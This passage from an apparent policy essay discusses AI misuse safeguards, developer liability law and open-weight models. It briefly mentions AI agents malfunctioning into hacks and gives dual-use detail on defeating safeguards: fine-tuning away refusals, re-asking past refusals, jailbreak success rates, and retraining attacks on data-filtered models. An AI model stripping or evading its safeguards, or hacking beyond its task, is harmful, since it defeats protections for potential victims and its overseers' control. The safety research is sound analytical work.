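The episode quickly became part of a political argument. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the safeguards had impaired defensive security and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code or their accounts get flagged in the middle of an attack. Delangue runs a business built on open models and has long opposed restricting them.

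His company was more cautious in its disclosure. It said the experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. Running a model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company, which would be a reason to use an open model even if commercial ones never refused. Hugging Face contained the attack and has not said how much time it lost to the refusals.

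Sacks's argument also leaves out the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A model that will analyse any attack code for a defender will also do so for a criminal who wants to improve the code. If the criminal can already use an equally good open-weight model, restricting a closed model burdens only the defender. If the closed model is much better, removing the restriction helps both, and it is uncertain who gains more.

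Vetting people in advance avoids some of this conflict. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published about a month after the breach, announced plans to expand the programme that gives vetted security workers fewer restrictions. The programme helps only those who apply before they need it. A small firm that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night can't wait for approval, and may not own a computer powerful enough to run a large open-weight model.

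### Prior restraint and later punishment

Some people object to advance restrictions even when they block little by mistake. American free-speech law has long had a version of this objection. Courts call a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it a prior restraint, and they are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that had let a judge shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper. Officials could still sue the paper for libel over what it printed, but the state could not silence it in advance.

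One reason for the distinction is that later punishment falls only on people a court finds to have broken the law, whereas a censor's rule affects everyone who wants to speak. Censoring speech also takes less work than prosecuting it, which requires gathering evidence and persuading a jury, and the public never learns what was blocked. Where the Supreme Court has allowed officials to review films before release, it has required them to prove their case and get a quick decision from a judge (*Freedman v. Maryland*, 1965).

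Like a censor, a chatbot's filter acts before anyone has done harm, applies to every user and puts no case to a judge. But the constitutional rule restricts the government, not private companies. A developer that declines to write something is legally closer to a newspaper that rejects a reader's letter. Users can also still write and publish the text themselves. And many blocked requests, such as one for working ransomware, are for help with an act and have little to do with expressing an opinion.

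The analogy is much closer when the state requires the filter or quietly presses for it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable. It had no power to ban them, but the Supreme Court treated the pressure as unconstitutional censorship. A government that pressed AI companies to block political topics could expect a similar challenge, although how far the constitution protects a chatbot's answers is disputed.

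Punishing people afterwards can also threaten free speech. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts blocked Hawaii's and California's laws against deceptive election deepfakes because they were broad enough to discourage parody and satire. People who fear a lawsuit may censor themselves as thoroughly as a filter would, but they can still choose to take the risk, and a court may later agree with them.

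### Should anyone make crime impossible?

The law professor Lawrence Lessig saw early that software could take away people's decision whether to obey a rule. People can choose to break a law against trespass, whereas a password keeps them out. *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) quotes Lessig's conclusion that "in the well implemented system, there is no civil disobedience".

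In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) calls government action meant to make a type of crime effectively impossible an "impossibility structure". Ordinary crime prevention, such as a steering lock, makes an offence harder in the hope that a rational thief will decide it isn't worth the trouble. It signals that people shouldn't commit the offence but leaves them able to, whereas an impossibility structure removes that choice. Rich thinks this matters because criminal justice assumes that people choose freely whether to obey the law and deserve punishment if they choose wrongly.

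Americans have resisted this kind of control before. In the 1970s a federal agency briefly required a device that kept new cars from starting unless the driver wore a seat belt. People complained of "Big Brotherism", and Congress barred the agency from requiring it. Later the government and carmakers began developing a system to detect alcohol and keep a drunk driver's car from moving. Rich (2012), in *The Perfect Non-Crime*, used this system to ask whether such devices wrongly deprive people of freedom. Campaigners against drunk driving had no such doubts and compared the system to a vaccine.

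Most restrictions on AI are not impossibility structures by Rich's definition, because private companies usually choose them, as a homeowner chooses to put bars on a window. Rich treats government mandates differently because they raise constitutional questions, threaten liberty and privacy more, and can be far more effective, since nobody may opt out. The European Union's ban on nudification systems without adequate safeguards comes closer to his definition. But a determined person may still find a jailbreak or an unlawful app, so the ban works partly by making the offence harder to commit.

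Brownsword, a British legal scholar, asks what people lose if technology prevents wrongdoing completely. He starts with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state conditions a violent teenager, Alex, so that he can no longer bear to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain protests that Alex has lost the capacity for moral choice. Brownsword argues that it is better for people to do right because they understand why than because they have no alternative. He rejects the more extreme view that it is better to choose evil than to be conditioned to do good. People must be alive and reasonably safe, he reasons, before they can lead moral lives.

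Brownsword values the opportunities citizens have under ordinary law to help decide what the rules should be and then to choose whether to follow them. A society that relied wholly on technology would remove that choice. It might also prevent citizens from helping to decide the rules, since they may not know about a problem that engineers have designed away.

The main difficulty for this argument is that people can choose between right and wrong only if they are able to do wrong, and other people are harmed when they do. Brownsword observes that no punishment can make up for the loss of an innocent life. It would also be hard to tell a girl whose classmate has circulated a fake nude of her that his freedom to make it was good for his moral development.

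The argument also counts against punishment if punishment becomes nearly certain. Someone who behaves well only because he knows the police will catch him is acting from fear, not conscience. Brownsword makes this point against a proposal to use technology only for detecting crimes. Anyone who accepts his point can't fully endorse the usual advice to make punishment more certain, because the certainty that deters people also leaves them less room to act for moral reasons.

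Brownsword considers a compromise in which technology would prevent only the gravest threats to people's basic interests, which nobody seriously disputes are wrong. People would remain free to commit lesser wrongs and be held responsible for them. He reaches no firm conclusion, but this seems the most defensible position for AI. Hardly anyone would defend the freedom to get instructions for a biological weapon, but people ought to decide for themselves whether to make a rude joke, and blocking every one would take away thousands of these small decisions.

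A refusal is also much milder than what the state did to Alex, because it leaves the person's mind alone. He can still reconsider, look elsewhere or give up. Gastaldo (2012) reports in *Is it Ethical to Make Crime Impossible?* that Rich worried most about measures that interfere with thoughts, such as drugs that reduce antisocial urges. A chatbot's filter changes what help a person can get, and he has already made his moral choice by the time he asks.

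### No trial, no appeal and no disobedience

A person accused of a crime hears the charge, can answer it before a neutral judge and can appeal, but when a classifier blocks a request, the user gets none of these protections. The company writes the rule, decides whether the user broke it and may give no reason. In the base-rate example, more than 99% of the blocked requests were harmless, and no criminal court would convict people on such evidence.

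A refusal can rest on weaker proof than a court would need, because the user loses only an answer and doesn't go to prison or get a criminal record. But he may lose years of work if a company closes his account, and he may face questioning if it reports him to the police. A company that takes those steps should have better evidence than a classifier's score, and should let the user reply unless warning him would put someone in danger.

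Publishing detailed rules would make blocks fairer, but it could also make them less effective. Anderljung and Hazell compare restrictions to speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are. Criminal law must state in advance what it forbids, even though some people will use the information to stay just within the law. Developers can at least tell users when a block occurs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* promises a notice whenever a classifier blocks a request, so the user knows to rephrase it or try another tool.

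The hardest loss to replace is the chance to break a rule for a good reason. A man who has been drinking may drive a dying friend to hospital because no ambulance can reach them. A prosecutor can decide not to charge him, and a court can accept that he had no choice, but if his car won't start because he has been drinking, he can't make the trip at all. Rich lists the prevention of beneficial crimes among the possible drawbacks of impossibility structures, along with the loss of debate about the law itself. People often discover that a law is unjust because someone breaks it and defends himself in public, and no such case can reach a court if nobody can break the law.

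The concern that restrictions would block justified lawbreaking is strongest where governments decide what AI models may discuss. A dissident who wants to get around his country's internet censorship is planning to break the law, and a model built to enforce that law would refuse to help him. The concern is weakest for biological weapons, since it is hard to imagine a good reason for releasing a pathogen in a city.

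People also accept many physical and technical barriers without seeing them as attacks on freedom. They lock their doors and fence their reservoirs, and Anderljung and Hazell note that internet providers block or slow traffic to some websites used for piracy. But a lock usually protects its owner's property and leaves the owner with a key, while a filter on a general-purpose model affects what millions of people can learn and make. Vetted access works somewhat like a key, but the company decides who gets one, and an honest person it turns down cannot appeal to a court.

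## Should developers answer for what their users do?

A company that decides who may use its model could also have to pay for the harm those people do with it. The voice-cloning fraudster lives abroad and has only $20,000. The developer of the tool he used has a known address, far more money and the ability to add safeguards, so a court could collect damages from it and give it a reason to make its product safer. But the developer did not commit the fraud, and the law rarely makes anyone pay damages for a stranger's crime.

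### What makes a good gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman studied third parties who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. He argued that penalising them for failing to do so is likely to work only under four conditions:

- practicable penalties do not deter serious misconduct;
- the third parties have too little reason of their own to prevent it;
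- they can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go;
- legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

AI developers only partly meet these conditions. Penalties barely deter a fraudster abroad, but they may deter a teenager whose school can easily identify him. Developers already have some reason to prevent misuse, since it embarrasses them and alarms their customers. FAR.AI found some leading models far easier to jailbreak than others, so that reason is evidently weaker at some companies.

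The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a jailbreak gets past the gatekeeper and a person whom one company turns away can try a competitor or an open-weight model. Whether the fourth can be met depends on the harm, since developers can recognise questions about biological weapons more easily than requests for fraudulent emails.

A developer that has to pay for misuse may also become too cautious. Suppose it earns one cent from a request that is worth $1 to the user, and that a fraud would do $2,500 of harm. Blocking the request benefits society if the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 2,500. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would block it if the chance were above about 1 in 250,000, because it would give up only a cent. It could raise its prices instead, but then some honest customers would leave.

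### Negligence and the criminal in between

A victim who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose criminals use a model for 3,000 frauds a year, each doing $2,500 of harm, and a classifier would prevent 2,000 of them. It would save victims $5 million. If it cost $3 million, including the inconvenience to honest users, leaving it out would be careless. If it cost $8 million, it would not.

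The claim can fail before a court reaches this calculation. American law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes, though some relationships create one. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company may have equally alarming conversations in its records, but it has not examined the user, and often no employee has read them.

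The other difficulty is that courts often treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. The main exception is when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an open counter, for example, can't escape responsibility just by blaming the thief.

Developers' own safety tests could help victims in court. A company that publishes a warning that its model may help novices make biological weapons can hardly call such misuse unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason to test less or publish less, unless courts also count a failure to test as carelessness.

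### Was the model a defective product?

Product liability law focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. In many states, a person who claims a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A competitor's better safeguards could serve as that alternative. If two chatbots are equally useful but only one writes ransomware, a jury may well ask why that one lacked a classifier like its competitor's.

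A product liability claim works only if an AI model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son took his own life following months of conversations with its characters. The court let her product liability claim proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) explains that claimants prefer this approach because a company has more trouble arguing that the constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech if those answers are a product. The judge in *Garcia* observed that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech.

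The court ruled only that the case could go forward, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The case also concerned harm to the user himself, whereas a company can more easily blame someone else when its customer has attacked a third person. Product makers are usually liable only for misuse they could have foreseen.

Fraud victims face a further obstacle because many states do not let people use product liability to recover financial losses unless there was also an injury or damage to property. The voice-cloning fraudster's victims have usually lost only money. A person hurt in an attack planned with a chatbot's help would not have this problem.

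### Helping a wrongdoer

A victim could instead argue that the developer aided and abetted the user. Three unanimous Supreme Court decisions have made this difficult.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had helped the group by letting it use their services and recommending its videos. The US Supreme Court held that this was not enough to make the companies liable, even if they knew that terrorists were among their users, because they had treated the group like everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

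Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Mexico said the makers knew that some dealers broke the law and could have supervised them more strictly. The Court replied that failing to stop other people's crimes is different from joining in them. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico had to fit its case into an exception. AI developers have no such statute, but the Court's account of aiding and abetting could still help them.

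In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a jury had ordered Cox, an internet provider, to pay music companies $1 billion, partly because it kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating songs. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a service provider is responsible for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intends the infringement, and that continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. A provider shows intent by encouraging infringement or by offering a service tailored to it.

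*Cox* is a copyright decision, so it doesn't bind courts in cases about fraud or violence. If those courts adopted its reasoning, the maker of a general chatbot would be fairly safe from liability, because it would be hard to argue that the company designed the chatbot for crime. A company that advertised an app for digitally undressing classmates in photographs would not be safe. Courts might also treat chatbots differently from internet connections, because Cox carried other people's files, whereas a chatbot composes the fraudulent letter itself.

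### Whose words are they?

That difference is also central to Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The law covers information from "another information content provider" and defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A defamatory comment can therefore make its writer liable, but not the site that hosts it.

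Tran points out that the user asked for a chatbot's answer but did not write it, the developer built the model but did not choose the words, and the model is not a legal person. Many lawyers doubt that Section 230 would protect the developer, because the model generates new content. During arguments in another case in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry or polemics would go beyond what the law protects.

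According to Tran, by April 2026 no developer had seriously relied on Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company won on ordinary defamation law instead. Tran suggests that developers avoid the Section 230 argument because, if they lost it, they might lose their free-speech defence as well. Whether Section 230 protects them therefore remains unsettled, largely because they have not asked a court to decide.

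### The cases now before the courts

British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting would test several of these rules. OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account months earlier, so the danger was easier to foresee than in most cases. The province still has to persuade the court that OpenAI owed the victims a duty to act and that acting would have made a difference. If the police had visited the shooter in June 2025 and found no crime, they might have left, and the attack eight months later might have happened anyway.

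An earlier suit is less clearly about misuse. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusion that she was plotting against him. If so, the chatbot may have helped form his intention, whereas a fraudster has already decided on his crime when he opens the tool. An intervening crime is less of an obstacle to a claim that the product made its user dangerous, because the company can't describe the crime as wholly independent of its product.

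No court appears to have ordered a chatbot's developer to pay for a crime that a user chose to commit. For now, developers face the cost of lawsuits, the embarrassment of disclosing internal messages, and the chance that a judge will break with past rulings and hold them liable. They may take more care than the law requires, or they may decide that the risk is small.

### The case for strong liability

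Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the existing rules are too weak for the most serious dangers. He favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took reasonable care. In the example of 3,000 frauds, a developer that installed the $3 million classifier would owe nothing under negligence law for the 1,000 frauds that remained. Under strict liability it would owe $2.5 million, so it would have a reason to look for better safeguards than a court would think to require.

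No company could pay for a pandemic, so Weil also proposes larger damages in smaller cases. Suppose a developer's decision creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, but a company worth much less than $1 trillion could not pay for most of the disaster. Suppose the decision also creates a 10% chance of a smaller incident that the company can afford. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages for that incident, the company's expected punitive damages would be $100 million, equal to the expected harm of the disaster. Weil would also have the law require insurance, so that a company could not take risks far beyond its means.

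The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and experts' estimates would differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. The plan also depends on smaller incidents coming first, so the money would come too late if the first successful misuse of a model for a biological attack were also the worst one.

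Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting, for which courts already impose strict liability. Such liability might also cover misuse. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), for example, the Alaska Supreme Court held a company strictly liable for damage from explosives it had stored, even though thieves had set them off deliberately to hide their theft.

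The comparison fits a few capabilities better than it fits AI in general. Courts usually ask whether an activity is uncommon and whether it remains highly dangerous even when people do it carefully. More than a billion people use AI, mostly for harmless things. A judge could more easily call a model abnormally dangerous if it gives expert help with pathogens than if it drafts emails.

In September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended a narrower rule to a Senate subcommittee, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Developers and deployers would be strictly liable when an AI-related cyberattack causes serious physical injury or death. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues more broadly that companies seeking vast revenues from AI should carry the risk instead of leaving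 it to society. This argument is about fairness as much as deterrence, and it holds even if no developer could have prevented the harm.

### Protection in exchange for certified safety

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits in exchange for voluntary supervision by a private body that the government has authorised. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, victims could not sue the developer in tort for harm that its customers did by misusing its models. This safe harbour would not exempt the developer from other laws, including those on civil rights and consumer protection.

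Ball thinks an ordinary government regulator would be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Several competing private bodies could instead try different technical standards and ways to check compliance. They would look at the whole company rather than a single model, because developers now change their models almost weekly. The precautions he lists include resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests.

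Critics worry that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments, and the banks that sold those investments paid the agencies' fees. Ball anticipates this problem and proposes safeguards, such as government oversight of the certifiers. But officials who lack the expertise to supervise developers may also struggle to oversee the certifiers.

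Another objection to a safe harbour is that victims lose their claim even when the certified safeguards fail. A safe harbour also fixes in advance what reasonable care requires, whereas courts can learn this from each case. A law could soften this by making certification strong evidence of care instead of a complete defence, or by requiring certified companies to pay into a compensation fund.

Ball's bargain also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. A company that expects to pay $40 million a year in claims over misuse will gladly spend $15 million on certification. But the Supreme Court's recent decisions might lead a company to expect to win nearly every case, and it would then have little to gain by joining.

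### Regulating uses instead of models

The opposite position is that developers of general tools should not answer for misuse at all. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that governments should regulate the use of AI and not its development. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, since nobody can guarantee that either will be safe whoever uses it. If developers had to guarantee this for their models, he argues, they would restrict access to them, and power would concentrate in a few large companies.

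Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compares a model to an electric motor, which someone can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that it makes sense to regulate the bomb rather than the motor. On this view, the company that turns a general image model into a nudify app is responsible for the app, and the lab that trained the model is not.

This division suits products with one obvious purpose better than it suits chatbots, where the same company often trains the model, runs the service and sees each request. Such a company is closer to a firm that operates motors on its customers' instructions than to one that sells them. Ball does not oppose rules on use, but adds that they can become burdensome and are not sufficient on their own. Such rules also leave victims with a claim against the user, who is the hardest party to find.

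### What happens when attackers and defenders buy the same AI

The economist Joshua Gans has modelled how much liability a provider should bear when both attackers and defenders use its service. His results, set out in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), suggest that more liability may not always reduce harm.

In the model, providers sell the same AI service to attackers, to the targets who defend themselves and to productive users outside the conflict. Liability raises providers' costs and therefore their prices. Attackers and defenders both buy less, but attacks are as likely to succeed as before, because success depends on how much each side uses relative to the other. If an attacker uses 40 units of computing and the target 60, halving both reduces what each side spends on the conflict but leaves the attacker with the same 40% share.

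A target that expects the provider to compensate it for a successful attack has less reason to defend itself, so its defence weakens and attackers' profits rise. Harm can increase as a result, but society as a whole can still be better off if the savings from a smaller arms race between attackers and targets exceed the extra harm.

As an example with invented figures, suppose successful attacks could do at most $250 million of harm, and the fraction of that harm attackers cause equals their share of the computing both sides use.

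| Cost to society | No liability | Higher price only | Higher price and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' computing | $40m | $20m | $20m |
| Defenders' computing | $60m | $30m | $20m |
| Harm from attacks | $100m | $100m | $125m |
| Value lost when productive users leave | $0 | $15m | $15m |
| Total | $200m | $165m | $180m |

The table includes the cost of computing but not the price customers pay, since a higher price only moves money to the provider. Liability, shown in the last column, increases harm by $25 million but still lowers the total by $20 million. If the higher price cost productive users $40 million instead of $15 million, the total would be $205 million and society would be better off without liability. For Gans, the best level of liability balances these effects. With a single provider, that level may be partial but is never full, as long as the service is worth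 having and attackers and defenders can still buy it. One likely reason is that a monopolist already charges high prices.

Gans then considers guardrails that stop misuse while preserving productive uses. When competition is strong, society does best if every provider has them, but each provider may gain by dropping its own. Suppose all providers but one refuse to help attackers. The remaining provider gets all the attackers' business, worth $10 million in profit, and the attacks do $50 million of harm. If the provider has to pay for 10% of the harm, or $5 million, it still gains $5 million. It would lose money only if it had to pay for more than 20%.

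High liability removes providers' temptation to drop their guardrails. Gans finds that, with high liability, a fixed number of providers and enough productive users, there is a stable outcome in which all providers keep their guardrails. The law can achieve the same thing by requiring guardrails from every provider. Liability would then be redundant, because no provider could profit by removing them.

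That result assumes better guardrails than anyone has built. Real guardrails block some harmless requests and let some attacks through, and a rule written this year may require the wrong guardrails next year. Liability could still give a company a reason to exceed the legal minimum. A national requirement also doesn't bind providers in countries that don't enforce it. But the model does provide a good answer to companies that say competition forces them to weaken their safeguards, because a rule that applies to all of them would protect the careful ones.

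### The White House and Congress

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asked Congress to limit state regulation. As Tran explains, it recommended barring states from holding developers responsible for crimes that other people commit with their models. Since most American negligence and product liability law is state law, this could remove the main ways to get compensation for misuse. The nearest precedent is the statute that protects gun makers.

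The framework would still let states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Tran expects disputes over where a duty to design a product safely ends and liability for its users' behaviour begins. California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis, is a clear rule about design. A state law that made developers keep adapting their safeguards to new kinds of misuse would be easier to challenge as a penalty for what users do, so states might write only narrow rules.

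A draft statute by Ball would set uniform national rules for developers but preserve the states' common law, including negligence.

At about the same time, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Despite its name, it differed sharply from the president's framework. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes what appears to be the same draft. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty over injuries, financial losses and psychological anguish. Victims would not have to prove that a better design existed if the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". Covering financial losses would matter a great deal to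 victims of fraud.

The draft resembles the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue developers over defective designs. A business that deploys an AI system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. The committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* adds that foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a system there. That would make it easier to sue them, though not necessarily to collect damages.

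In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it mainly covers transparency, audits and the overriding of state laws. The override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, senators were negotiating a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also let the government stop model releases and would override state AI laws.

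Then a series of hacks by AI agents changed the debate. Most were malfunctions rather than misuse, but the bills that followed could also cover developers whose customers use agents as weapons. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for companies to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

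Their bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must currently prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A criminal who sends an agent to break into a bank clearly meets that test, but the agent's developer usually does not. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, thinks companies will find it harder to claim ignorance after several incidents.

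The bill would not require such intent from developers. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Murphy said executives could go to jail. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and legislatures seldom imprison people for negligence alone. The threat of jail might get an executive's attention where a fine would not, but it might also make a company refuse legitimate security work.

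The White House moved towards liability too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the administration wanted lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, foresees conflict over who will pay. This push may be consistent with the March framework, since an administration can want companies to answer for agents that act on their own and still protect them when a customer commits the crime. But defendants would have a strong reason to blame the customer, and in many cases both the user's instructions and the agent's own choices will have contributed to the harm.

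The same month, Trahan proposed a broader bill, the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, they began preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

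None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They will probably need President Trump's agreement, because he could veto a bill from the new Congress. Until one becomes law, state courts will go on deciding most claims under rules that judges developed for guns, hotels and explosives.

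## What changes when model weights are published?

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over how people use it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the developer can no longer detect misuse, improve safeguards for everyone, choose who uses the model or withdraw it.

### How publication weakens both approaches

Classifiers and account bans work only on a service that somebody controls. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, so they come with the download, but users can remove them by fine-tuning the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have consistently undone existing protections with a few hundred further training steps or fewer. One person who does this can share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to remove the safeguards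 themselves.

Some open models barely refuse in the first place. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally turned down one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software, although it seemed harder to jailbreak than other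 Chinese open models.

Publishing the weights also removes a source of evidence. If the voice-cloning fraudster runs an open model on his own laptop, no provider can report him or give the police records of his use.

The largest open models are harder to use in private. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what an ordinary home computer has. Most people would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which keeps payment records, or use a host that runs the model for them and could add its own classifiers. But users can choose a careless host, and small models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer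 graphics card match the best models within a year or less.

### What still works

Courts can still punish users whom the police identify without the developer's help, such as a teenager whose classmates know what he shared or a fraudster traced through his bank account. Publication therefore hinders the police most when only the developer would have noticed the crime, as with the hacking campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025.

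The police can still arrest someone for preparing a biological attack, but an open model lets him do all his reading and planning without alerting anyone. The most useful restriction against this kind of misuse would be one that stays in the model after he downloads it.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can add knowledge it never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They first searched every document for terms connected with biological weapons research. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest, about 8% of the main training data. In a less strict version, a small classifier checked the flagged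 documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers tested the models on biology questions that served as a proxy for dangerous material, which they wanted to avoid handling. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests, but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

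The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as earlier protections had withstood. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to give them the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects.

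O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle is finding good text to train on. The dataset and tests for their experiment cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This difficulty would stop a lone novice, but not a government or a well-funded group.

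Filtered models could still easily find an answer when the prompt included a passage containing it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring if a novice would need an expert to explain the passage.

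The models were small and far weaker than the leading ones, and the tests covered factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project.

Filtering seems to work on facts but not on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering succeeds when the knowledge is precise and appears in only a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering could make a published model less useful for biological weapons but would not hinder the fraudster, because a persuasive lie about a relative in trouble requires no rare knowledge.

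### Modules that a developer can delete

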